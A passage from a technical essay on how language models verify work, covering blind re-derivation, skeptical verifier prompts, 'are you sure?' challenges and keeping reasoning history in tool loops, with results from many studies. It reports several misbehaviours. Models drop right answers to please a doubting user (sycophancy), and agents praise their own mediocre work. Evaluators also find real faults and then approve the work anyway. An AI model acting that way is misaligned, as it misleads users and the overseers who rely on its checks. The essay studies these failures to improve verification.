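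The two results may differ because the tasks did. ChatGPT had to recall a fact, while Braun's models were given a text to classify and could answer in only one word. Both results are reasons to prefer open questions in a verification step, since a yes-or-no question can shift the verifier's threshold in a direction that is hard to predict.

### Newer models

Llama 65B is an old model that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so the size of its gains is a poor guide to what current models would achieve. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) ran Chain-of-Verification on three newer open models as a baseline for their own system. They tested it on competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships. The method beat an ordinary step-by-step answer in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. The reasoning version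 of Qwen3-Next 80B improved from 36% to 70% on the family puzzles, but solved only one more of the 30 mathematics problems. These comparisons are with unverified answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from hiding the draft.

Lin and colleagues tested blind re-derivation as a way of judging other models' answers. Each judge first answered the question without seeing the answer under review, then received its own answer as a reference in the judging prompt. This made the judges' verdicts depend much more on whether they could answer the question themselves. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging for judges whose own accuracy was above 50%, though the researchers don't expect that threshold to hold for other tests. They also warn that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a right answer because it doesn't match.

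In *Do I Really Know?* (February 2026), Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues hid a model's first answer from it while building training data. For each example, the model answered a trivia question, and a stronger model wrote a related question to test that answer. The first model answered the related question without seeing its original answer, then answered the original question again in light of that exchange. If its two answers to the original question agreed, the example ended with the answer, and otherwise it ended with a refusal. The researchers joined these stages into one text and trained the model on it, but excluded the false statements from the training objective so that the model would not learn them.

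On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, one version of this training cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. The tradeoff was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B, whose wrong answers fell by 4.7 percentage points and right answers by 4.9. Sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagree, which requires no extra training, did almost as well on Gemma, with 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong.

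The trained model writes the whole sequence in one response, so it can see its first answer when it answers the test question. It evidently learned something useful from examples of blind checking, even though its own checks are not blind. These experiments used small and medium-sized models and questions with short, definite answers.

### Is it the hiding or the extra step?

A blind design usually adds a step as well as hiding information, and the extra step might help on its own. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, separated the two effects in an experiment with models that read both images and text. They paired each of 499 images of odd scenes with a false sentence describing the ordinary version. For example, an image of salt going into coffee came with a sentence saying it was sugar. They call it contextual sycophancy when such a sentence overrides what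 the image shows.

In their isolated design, a "witness" call describes the image with the question in view but not the sentence. An "arbiter" call then sees the question, the sentence and the witness's report, with instructions to trust a confident witness over a conflicting sentence. The "leaky witness" control uses the same two calls but shows the sentence to the witness as well. The difference between these designs is therefore the effect of hiding the sentence. The percentages of right answers were:

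| | All in one call | Leaky witness | Isolated witness | Effect of hiding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% | +20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% | +8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% | +3.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% | −5.2 |

For five of the models, switching to two calls with new instructions raised accuracy more than hiding the sentence did. Qwen3-Instruct was most accurate with everything in one call. Hiding the sentence clearly helped GPT-5.1, but the test used 499 images, so chance could explain much of the smaller differences, including Kimi's drop in accuracy.

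The comparison step was again important. When Lai and Huang scored the isolated witness's report directly, GPT-5.1 got only 49.7%. Adding the arbiter raised scores for all six models by 20 to 44 points, though some of that gain may only reflect the arbiter turning a long description into a direct answer.

The results also depend on which model wrote the false sentences. When GPT-4o replaced Gemini's original sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with everything in one call was 68%, compared with 7.9% on the originals. On the new sentences, three of the four models tested did better with everything in one call than with an isolated witness.

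Many of the questions were also strange. For one that asked what food people usually heat in a microwave, the only accepted answer was "ice cream", because the image showed ice cream. A model that answered the question as worded would be marked wrong, so two calls may have helped partly by making it clearer that the answer should describe the image.

The experiment is only an analogy for self-verification, since the hidden text came from outside and was always false in these cases. A proposer's answer is often right, and hiding a right answer removes useful information. Still, the leaky control shows that one could easily attribute a gain to hiding the text when it came mostly from dividing the task. The two-step variant of Chain-of-Verification raises the same problem, because it hides the draft and adds a prompt at the same time.

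### When the verifier can't start again

Deriving the answer again without seeing the proposed one works well for a date or a number. For a long proof or a large patch, the verifier would have to repeat most of the proposer's work, and might fail even when it could have checked the finished result. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of difficult mathematics problems, gives some evidence that checking is easier than solving. Three models checked their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so the models must have recognised some of their errors.

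*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) narrows the verifier's task further by having a separate component propose possible errors. The verifier receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is real. It has to see the solution because it must read the step that may be wrong.

Some designs show the verifier only part of the work. In *ODSA* (2026), the verifier sees the problem and the final answer but not the supporting argument. It tries to refute the answer and, if it fails, solves the problem itself to confirm the answer. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, can send a single important step to a verifier, along with the earlier results it depends on. The verifier has its own computing tools, so it can recalculate that step without repeating the whole derivation.

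A verifier can also work out a problem's requirements, rather than its answer, before seeing the proposed answer. In Zhong and colleagues' system, a model lists the facts and constraints in a problem before any model translates the proposed reasoning into a form that programs can check. A model that saw the reasoning first might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. Compared with doing both steps in a single call, separating them raised accuracy from 88.4% to 94.7% on 150 planning tasks and from 86.7% to 90.0% on 30 mathematics problems, but lowered it from 70.7% to 69.3% on 150 family puzzles. As in other blind designs, the extra call may account for some of the gain. To check a patch this way, a verifier would write tests from the bug report before reading the code.

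Comparing answers is harder for open-ended work. Two good essays, or two good ways of reorganising a program, may have little in common, so a difference between them isn't evidence of an error. Even short answers can differ and both be correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that comparison with a reference can fail to recognise correct answers that are less specific or that give only some of the many answers to a question.

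Comparing the answers can also go wrong if the verifier's own answer serves as the standard. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested models on marking students' answers to physics questions. Giving GPT-5.2 the official solution reduced its average error from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks. When given a deliberately false solution, every model marked less accurately than with no solution, and some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false one. A blind verifier's mistaken answer could cause the same kind of error if the comparison prompt presents it as correct.

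It is therefore better to treat a mismatch as a reason to check again than as a verdict. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models write problems for one another, takes this approach. When any solver's answer differs from the problem author's, a verifier receives the problem, the author's answer and all the different solutions with their reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and, if so, which candidate is right. The system can replace the author's answer this way, but the verifier doesn't run if every solver makes the same mistake as the author.

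## What does a skeptical instruction add, and what does it cost?

People who open a new session for a check often also change the instruction. The hospital analyst might write, "Assume this finding is wrong unless you can confirm it." This reject-by-default instruction makes the verifier flag anything it can't confirm. If it rejects the 312 duplicates, she can't tell whether the empty context or the skeptical instruction led to the rejection.

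Changing the context and changing the instruction may also fix different problems. A harsher instruction could offset a threshold that has become too lenient, as some models' thresholds did after an audit. It can't restore a lost ability to tell good work from bad, which is the problem Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches. The clearest evidence on skepticism comes from experiments that vary the instruction and keep the context fixed.

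### Four more errors for sixteen good findings

Suppose a proposer produces 100 findings, 20 of them wrong, and we can check them with either the ordinary verifier from the earlier example or a skeptical one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary verifier | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 35% |
| Wrong findings left in | 8 | 4 |
| Right findings thrown out | 12 | 28 |
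| Discrimination, d′ | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Threshold, c | 0.39 | −0.23 |

The skeptical verifier leaves half as many errors as the ordinary one, but it is no better at distinguishing wrong findings from right ones. It flags 20 more findings, of which 4 are wrong and 16 are right. The extra flags still have some value, since 20 findings picked at random from the 76 that the ordinary verifier kept would include only about 2 errors.

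The skeptical verifier is preferable if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true when a colleague can recheck each flagged finding in a few minutes and the rest go into a published paper. If a program deletes whatever the verifier flags, the ordinary verifier is probably better. The choice also depends on how many findings are wrong. With 5 wrong findings in the hundred, the skeptical verifier would throw out 19 more right findings for each extra error it caught, compared with one if 50 were wrong.

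When skepticism only moves the threshold, a developer can get the same effect without harsh wording. The verifier could rate each finding from 1 to 10, and the developer could flag everything below 8 instead of everything below 6. She can also choose the cut-off after seeing the ratings on work she has already checked.

### Wording that makes a verifier stricter

An instruction can make a verifier stricter without asking it to be skeptical. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a description of a small program and correct code for it, and asked whether the code met the description. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% when it had to offer a fix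 for any fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by only 6 and 11 points, and on the other two test sets, having to explain sometimes helped them.

Every program in that study was correct, so it couldn't show whether the longer instructions also caught more bugs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) followed up with five models, pairing each correct program with a buggy one. The table compares the plain yes-or-no question with the full instruction, which also asks for an explanation and a fix. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

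| Model and test set | Detection | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 97.6% → 100% | 26.2% → 73.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.03 → 2.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 93.4% → 94.6% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 1.29 → 1.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, MBPP | 94.8% → 95.7% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 1.34 → 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | 72.5% → 70.0% | 52.5% → 77.5% | 0.54 → −0.23 |

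With the full instruction, GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. (d′, a measure of discrimination, has no finite value when the detection rate is 100%.) Across the three test sets, discrimination changed little for Gemini and Claude but fell on all three for Mistral and Llama. On QuixBugs, which has only 40 pairs, Llama with the instruction flagged correct programs more often than buggy ones.

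Under the full instruction, the model gives its verdict first, then an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no. The request for faults and fixes is a more likely cause of a rejection than the act of explaining, because it implies that something needs fixing. A model that follows the order explains only after giving its verdict, so explaining can't have caused the rejection. Shahriar and colleagues found much the same when they presented a code review as a search for threats, which moved detection and false alarms in the same direction.

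Small differences in these figures are weak evidence, because Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval under the same full instruction was 36.0% in the main results and 46.0% in a later experiment in the same paper.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed how strict verifiers were without changing the prompt. Their verifiers read mathematical solutions step by step and name the first wrong step. The researchers took faulty solutions that a verifier accepted on some runs and correctly rejected on others, and recorded the verifier's internal state just before it wrote about the faulty step. They used the average difference in that state between accepting and rejecting runs as a direction for strictness.

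They then pushed Qwen3-8B's internal state in that direction while it checked new solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human annotators had marked the errors. At the best setting, the model rejected a third of the faulty solutions it had previously approved. A push towards leniency, derived in the same way from correct solutions, removed up to 56.5% of its false rejections. Each push was applied to every solution and made the opposite kind of mistake more common.

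The stricter setting also affected how the verifier worked. In one case, it had approved the step x − 16 + 100 − 25 = x + 44 by repeating the faulty arithmetic. In the stricter setting, it did the calculation itself and got x + 59. So a verifier may miss an error it is able to find, and strictness can prompt it to check.

### When does a stricter prompt improve the checking?

Zhou and colleagues also compared two ordinary prompts, one of which told the verifier to "be as critical as possible". Averaged over the four sets of problems in ProcessBench, the results were:

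| | Faulty solutions with the error located | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, basic prompt | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critical prompt | 16.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 55.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, critical prompt | 60.6% | 16.8% |

With the critical prompt, the smaller model found slightly more errors but rejected many more correct solutions. The larger model found more errors and rejected slightly fewer correct solutions, so its checking improved. However, the prompt also included an instruction to use "proper verification, recalculation, or reflection", and Qwen3-8B used about 27% more computation under it. The extra work may explain the improvement better than the critical tone does, and the experiment didn't test the two parts of the prompt separately.

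The paper describes the critical prompt as an improvement for both models because its F1 score rose on every set of problems. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the success rates on faulty and correct solutions, and it depends mostly on the lower one. For the 1.7B model, a gain of 4 points on faulty solutions therefore outweighed a loss of 25 points on correct ones. Someone who has to read the rejections might well disagree that this is an improvement, because the model rejects more correct solutions.

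Zhou and colleagues did better by making strictness depend on the solution. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from the verifier's internal state, whether a solution was probably right. They then pushed the verifier to be stricter on solutions that seemed wrong and more lenient on those that seemed right. With the critical prompt in place, this raised the share of errors Qwen3-8B located from 60.6% to 63.7%, with no increase in false rejections. When pushed to be stricter on every solution, the verifier located about as many errors as when pushed only on the suspect ones, but it rejected many more correct solutions. Training the classifier took thousands of labelled examples.

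A skeptical verifier can also get new information by asking for it. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a procedure called Prover-Verifier Deliberation, in which a prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier, in its own conversation, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover may then defend or change its answer. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has not changed it.

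The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, and compared a standard instruction with one that told Haiku to challenge by default. They tested both on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| | Standard | Challenge by default |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted as reliable | 77% | 65% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 84.2% | 89.9% |
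| Accuracy of the rest | 52.2% | 60.9% |

In counts, the standard verifier held back 22 of 46 wrong answers and 24 of 152 right ones, while the stricter verifier held back 27 of 40 wrong answers and 42 of 158 right ones. The d′ was 0.95 for the standard verifier and 1.08 for the stricter one, a difference well within the noise for so few wrong answers. The stricter instruction again mostly lowered the threshold for holding back an answer, even though it also led to more rounds of questioning.

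Even this comparison is uncertain, because the variation between runs seems to be at least as large as the effect of the instruction. In other runs, reported in the paper's appendix, the standard procedure accepted only 54.5% of answers, and 93.5% of those were right, which makes it look stricter than the challenge-by-default version above.

Asking questions doesn't help if the verifier accepts any confident reply. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this weakness to Gemini Flash-Lite, which verified answers from the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the answers it accepted, 97.3% were right, but so were 90.7% of those it didn't accept, so its verdict seemed to carry little information.

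These figures are weaker evidence against Flash-Lite than they appear. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only about 11 wrong answers, and Flash-Lite held back about 8 of them. Because nearly all the answers were right, the ones it held back and the ones it accepted could not differ much in accuracy. Its more obvious fault was that it also held back about 41% of the right answers, which would be odd if it accepted any confident reply.

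A stricter instruction can't make up for knowledge the verifier lacks, either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, 15.2% of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right, compared with about 22% of those it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess.

### Challenges in the same conversation

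The simplest skeptical instruction is to ask "are you sure?" after an answer. The verifier inherits the whole conversation, and the user adds only doubt. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran what they called the FlipFlop experiment on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models answered classification questions from seven tasks, and then a simulated user challenged each answer in one of five ways. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

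If we treat a changed answer as a flag, we can analyse the challenges like any other verifier. The rates are averages over models and tasks, so the d′ values calculated from them are approximate.

| Challenge | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 30.6% | 21.4% | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | 36.4% | 24.8% | 0.33 |
| The user claims a PhD and disagrees | 57.8% | 43.9% | 0.35 |
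| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 64.2% | 52.2% | 0.31 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 68.9% | 54.4% | 0.38 |

The skeptical wording more than doubled the share of right answers that models abandoned, but hardly affected how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Models changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, but not by enough to make up for the right answers they lost. A model that starts with 70 right answers out of 100 and is asked "are you sure?" would abandon about 17 of them. It would also change about 11 of its 30 wrong answers, some to other wrong answers, so it would end up with fewer right answers than it started with.

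In the last three challenges, the model also learns that someone disagrees, so part of their effect is probably sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. A separate verifier can be told to reject by default without being given an opinion about the particular answer.

Later repeats suggest the problem now depends heavily on the model. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model went from 169 right answers to 174 after "are you sure?", correcting 7 wrong answers and abandoning only 2 right ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 67, so a newer model is not necessarily steadier. Reasoning models can also drop a right answer after simple questioning, which *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls "self-doubt".

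Two small models tested in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 42% and 43% of cases under various kinds of pressure. When they started with a wrong answer, the same pressure led them to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. We would expect some imbalance, because there are several wrong answers to switch to and only one right one. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that challenges that supply no alternative answer make models abandon right answers without leading them to correct wrong ones.

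Even when a model is told to doubt its answer within a single response, the check can also become a formality. Sedoc and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as both prover and verifier in one response, and it always accepted its own argument unless the instructions forced it to raise a challenge first. Then it accepted 63% of its answers. The accepted answers were right 83.9% of the time and the others 70.3%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, roughly half that of the separate Haiku verifier told to challenge by default. This suggests that separating the verifier helps even when both verifiers have demanding instructions. But the two setups also use different models, and the separate one makes several times as many calls.

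### Why developers separate first

In a March 2026 engineering post for Anthropic, Prithvi Rajasekaran argued for using a separate evaluator and making it skeptical, based on his work on a system in which Claude writes whole applications over several hours. Agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was still generous towards another model's work, but he found making it skeptical "far more tractable" than making the generator critical of its own work.

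The evaluator still took several rounds of tuning. Early versions found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. Rajasekaran read their logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and revised the prompt. The final evaluator had a harsher tone, but it also clicked through the running application, graded it against agreed criteria (27 for one stage) and failed any stage that fell below a fixed standard.

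In his main comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose game didn't respond to input, while the full system built one whose game was playable, at more than 20 times the cost. The full system also had a planning agent and a much more detailed specification, so the comparison doesn't show what either the separation or the skepticism contributed. He gives no false-alarm rate, and he judged the evaluator's verdicts by whether they matched his own. His account is a developer's experience, useful as evidence of the effort it takes to tune an evaluator.

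He also found that the evaluator's value depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, it was an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably, though it still helped on harder parts. One reason to expect this, illustrated by the invented batch of findings, is that a skeptic has fewer errors to catch and more good work to reject as the proposer's error rate falls.

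### Evidence for each objection

A harsh tone encourages a verifier to object more readily to what it already sees, but a demand for evidence makes it look for something that exists only if the objection is right. In the hospital example, a verifier that rejects the 312 duplicates could be required to show two rows that the count treats as duplicates but that record different visits. The analyst could check in seconds that two such rows have the same patient number and different admission dates. No such pair would exist if the finding were right, so the demand should block more false objections than true ones, which would improve discrimination.

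Jin and Chen's data suggest that false objections often lack specific evidence. They classified 4,190 explanations in which models had rejected correct code. Almost half claimed a logical error, often without an example that would expose it, and another 14% invented a requirement. They recommend making the reviewer cite the exact requirement and give an input for which the code fails, but don't test this.

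A model's explanation is a poor substitute for evidence. When models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly but named the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and test set. Jin and Chen also found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of these, GPT-4o rejected the code even though its explanation supported accepting it. GPT-4o itself made these assessments, so they are only a rough guide.

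The closest experiment uses the fix that a model proposes when it rejects a program. A filter runs the original and the fixed version on tests. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, and upholds it if only the fixed version passes. Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while the number of buggy programs accepted rose only slightly.

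These gains probably overstate what a verifier could achieve in ordinary use. The filter ran the benchmark's tests, which nearly define which programs are correct, along with some that GPT-4o had written. A developer with such complete tests would have little need for a model's opinion. The result shows that running the code can expose unfounded objections, but it doesn't show how well a verifier would do if it had to find the evidence itself.

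In their earlier study, Jin and Chen instructed the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two point by point. The share of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o recognised as correct rose from 52.4% to 85.4%. But the set contained no faulty code, so greater leniency could explain the rise.

Requiring evidence could also lower the detection rate. A failing input is easy to show, but a gap in a proof or a missing caveat in a report may be hard to demonstrate briefly, so a verifier that must give evidence might not report it. The verifier might also invent evidence, so a person or a program still has to check it.

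## When does keeping the reasoning history help?

A verifier that has to produce evidence often needs several steps to find it. Agents take these steps in a tool loop, in which the model reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine or a test runner, reads the result, and continues reasoning from there. Developers deliberately keep the reasoning from each step in the context. This serves a different purpose from giving a verifier a fresh context.

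Suppose the hospital analyst's assistant notices that some patients have discharge dates earlier than their admission dates. It reasons that someone may have swapped the two date columns, or that some dates have the day and month reversed. It runs a program to list the affected rows and gets 40, all from one ward whose other rows look normal. Swapped columns would have affected the whole ward, so the assistant drops that explanation. It then reverses the day and month in the 40 admission dates, counts again and finds that no impossible stays remain.

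If the program that runs the loop had deleted the reasoning, the model would still have its two commands and their results, but not its reasons for running them or any record that it had considered swapped columns and ruled them out. It could redo the reasoning, but that would take more text and might produce a different conclusion.

The model retains nothing between requests, so its reasoning stays in the context only if the developer's program sends it back or the service stores it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* shows this with a question about the weather in Paris. The model o4-mini returns its reasoning and a call to a weather function. The developer's program runs the function, adds the result (16.3 degrees), and sends everything back, including the reasoning. The model then answers. This takes two requests but counts as one turn, since the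 user has spoken only once.

Keeping the reasoning history can help a tool loop finish its task, but it can also make a verifier's verdict less reliable. In the loop, the note that rules out swapped columns prevents a second test of the same idea. A verifier given that note sees the proposer's conclusion before checking the dates itself. If the note is wrong, the loop may waste some steps, while the verifier may approve the mistake it was supposed to find.

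### What dropping the history costs

MiniMax (2025) published scores for its M2 model with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds, because many users' programs were leaving that reasoning out. M2 alternates between reasoning and using tools, which MiniMax calls "interleaved thinking", and MiniMax says the model carries forward plans, hypotheses, constraints and intermediate conclusions.

| M2's score on | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept |
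|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Tau² (customer service) | 64 | 87 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 |

Keeping the reasoning history helps least on software bugs. This may be because a half-finished patch and its failing tests already record much of what the agent was doing, whereas a customer service conversation leaves less of a record.

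OpenAI reports smaller gains. In its *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the score on Tau-Bench Retail rises from 73.9% to 78.2% when a developer switches to the interface that passes earlier reasoning back, because the model no longer has to rebuild its plan after each call. OpenAI found that its older reasoning models improved by about 3% on SWE-bench. It gives much the same advice for GPT-5.5.

The largest published differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's own harness, the program that connects the model to the game. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages when the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced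 the cutoff with a summary, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published a score only for the two changes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the reasoning.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran a similar comparison with a newer model in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a harness in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep with one that preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. With the second harness, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting and from 35.2% to 96.7% with the reasoning setting at "none". If Astra wrote no hidden reasoning in the "none" runs, the rise there must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses, not from retained reasoning.

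All these figures measure task success, not how many of its own errors the model detected. A model that retains its plan can solve more puzzles without being any better at judging whether a solution is right. Most of the figures also come from the companies that sell the models.

The gains also depend on training. OpenAI trains its recent models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's service discarded the reasoning after each turn, and OpenAI said it had trained them to work without it in ordinary conversation. They needed it only during a turn that included tool calls.

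### Independent tests

Researchers outside the companies have found much less agreement. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, gave eight open models tasks of two to eight user turns that required calls to software tools. In one condition, they deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept every action and result. They kept the reasoning within the current turn because some providers reject a request without it. An automatic checker graded the outcome without information about the condition.

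| Tasks solved | Earlier reasoning kept | Deleted | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) |
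| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

Without their reasoning history, two models did much worse, four hardly changed and two improved slightly. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include both the worst loss and two of the smallest changes. Missing facts alone are unlikely to explain Baichuan's decline, because it could still see every command and result. On one task, it reached the right outcome in four calls with its reasoning history, but stopped after one call when the history was removed. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped such models continue with their own approach more than it stored information they needed. Qwen3-8B managed without the history but was sometimes much less efficient, and in one session it took 410 calls to do what had taken 6.

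*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3% to 5% on the same family of tasks. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B, whose interval lies below that range. The two studies used different harnesses, so even for one model the benefit may depend on details of the set-up.

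Whether keeping the reasoning history helps depends on the task. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) paused agents partway through a task and let each continue with and without its earlier reasoning. On HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several passages, removing the reasoning lowered four models' scores by between 9 and 23 percentage points. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory described in text, removing it made no clear difference to the Qwen3 models, but gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and 3 with it. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping the reasoning lowered the average outcome on three of four tasks in which a model pursued a social goal through conversation, such as getting someone to donate money.

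A model may often not need its full reasoning history if it has written down its conclusions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), removing the earlier thought blocks of two Qwen models made no clear difference as long as the notes in their visible replies stayed in the context. The models' current reasoning was switched off in that comparison, so the result may not hold when it is on. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B hit the length limit in 112 of 400 cases when it was given only its past commands, without notes or thoughts, compared with 5 when everything was kept. It seems to have had to work out a lot again when it had only the commands.

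History is much less useful once the task changes. Wisznia and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B a series of different ScienceWorld tasks, either in one continuous session or with a new session for each. With reasoning kept, the model solved 17 of 96 later tasks in the continuous session and 30 in new sessions. With reasoning dropped, it solved 13 and 26, so the visible record of earlier tasks was enough to hurt performance, much like the context pollution found in ordinary conversations. The experiment used one small model and allowed at most ten calls per task, but it is relevant to self-verification because checking finished work is more like starting a new task than continuing the old one.

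### Second thoughts without new evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence against some developers' hope that a model with its history in view will catch its own mistakes if it keeps thinking. Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback, and accuracy tended to fall. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. That procedure can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it requires already knowing the correct answer.

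A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), also found little convincing evidence that models can correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training did help. Most of this work predates reasoning models, which often check themselves without being asked.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what such checks achieve in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and human reviewers of a sample judged 94% of the marks correct. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first possible answer as reflection, then compared each answer with the next.

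More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The small gain in accuracy is stronger evidence that the checks were poor than the 90% figure. A model that goes from 70% to 72% has, on balance, corrected one in fifteen of its wrong answers. The 90% figure doesn't by itself show that the checks were poor, because a check should confirm a right answer.

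Reflection seemed useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions containing either one or six possible answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longer, six-answer solutions scored about 4 points higher, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed only 0.3 points.

Later work is, if anything, more pessimistic. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning in which a model finishes one solution and then tries others. They excluded problems where the model stayed right throughout. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, 5.4% of the remaining cases went from wrong to right and 15.5% from right to wrong. Across five models and two benchmarks, the share that went from wrong to right never exceeded 7.1%, and the share that went from right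 to wrong never fell below 13.0%.

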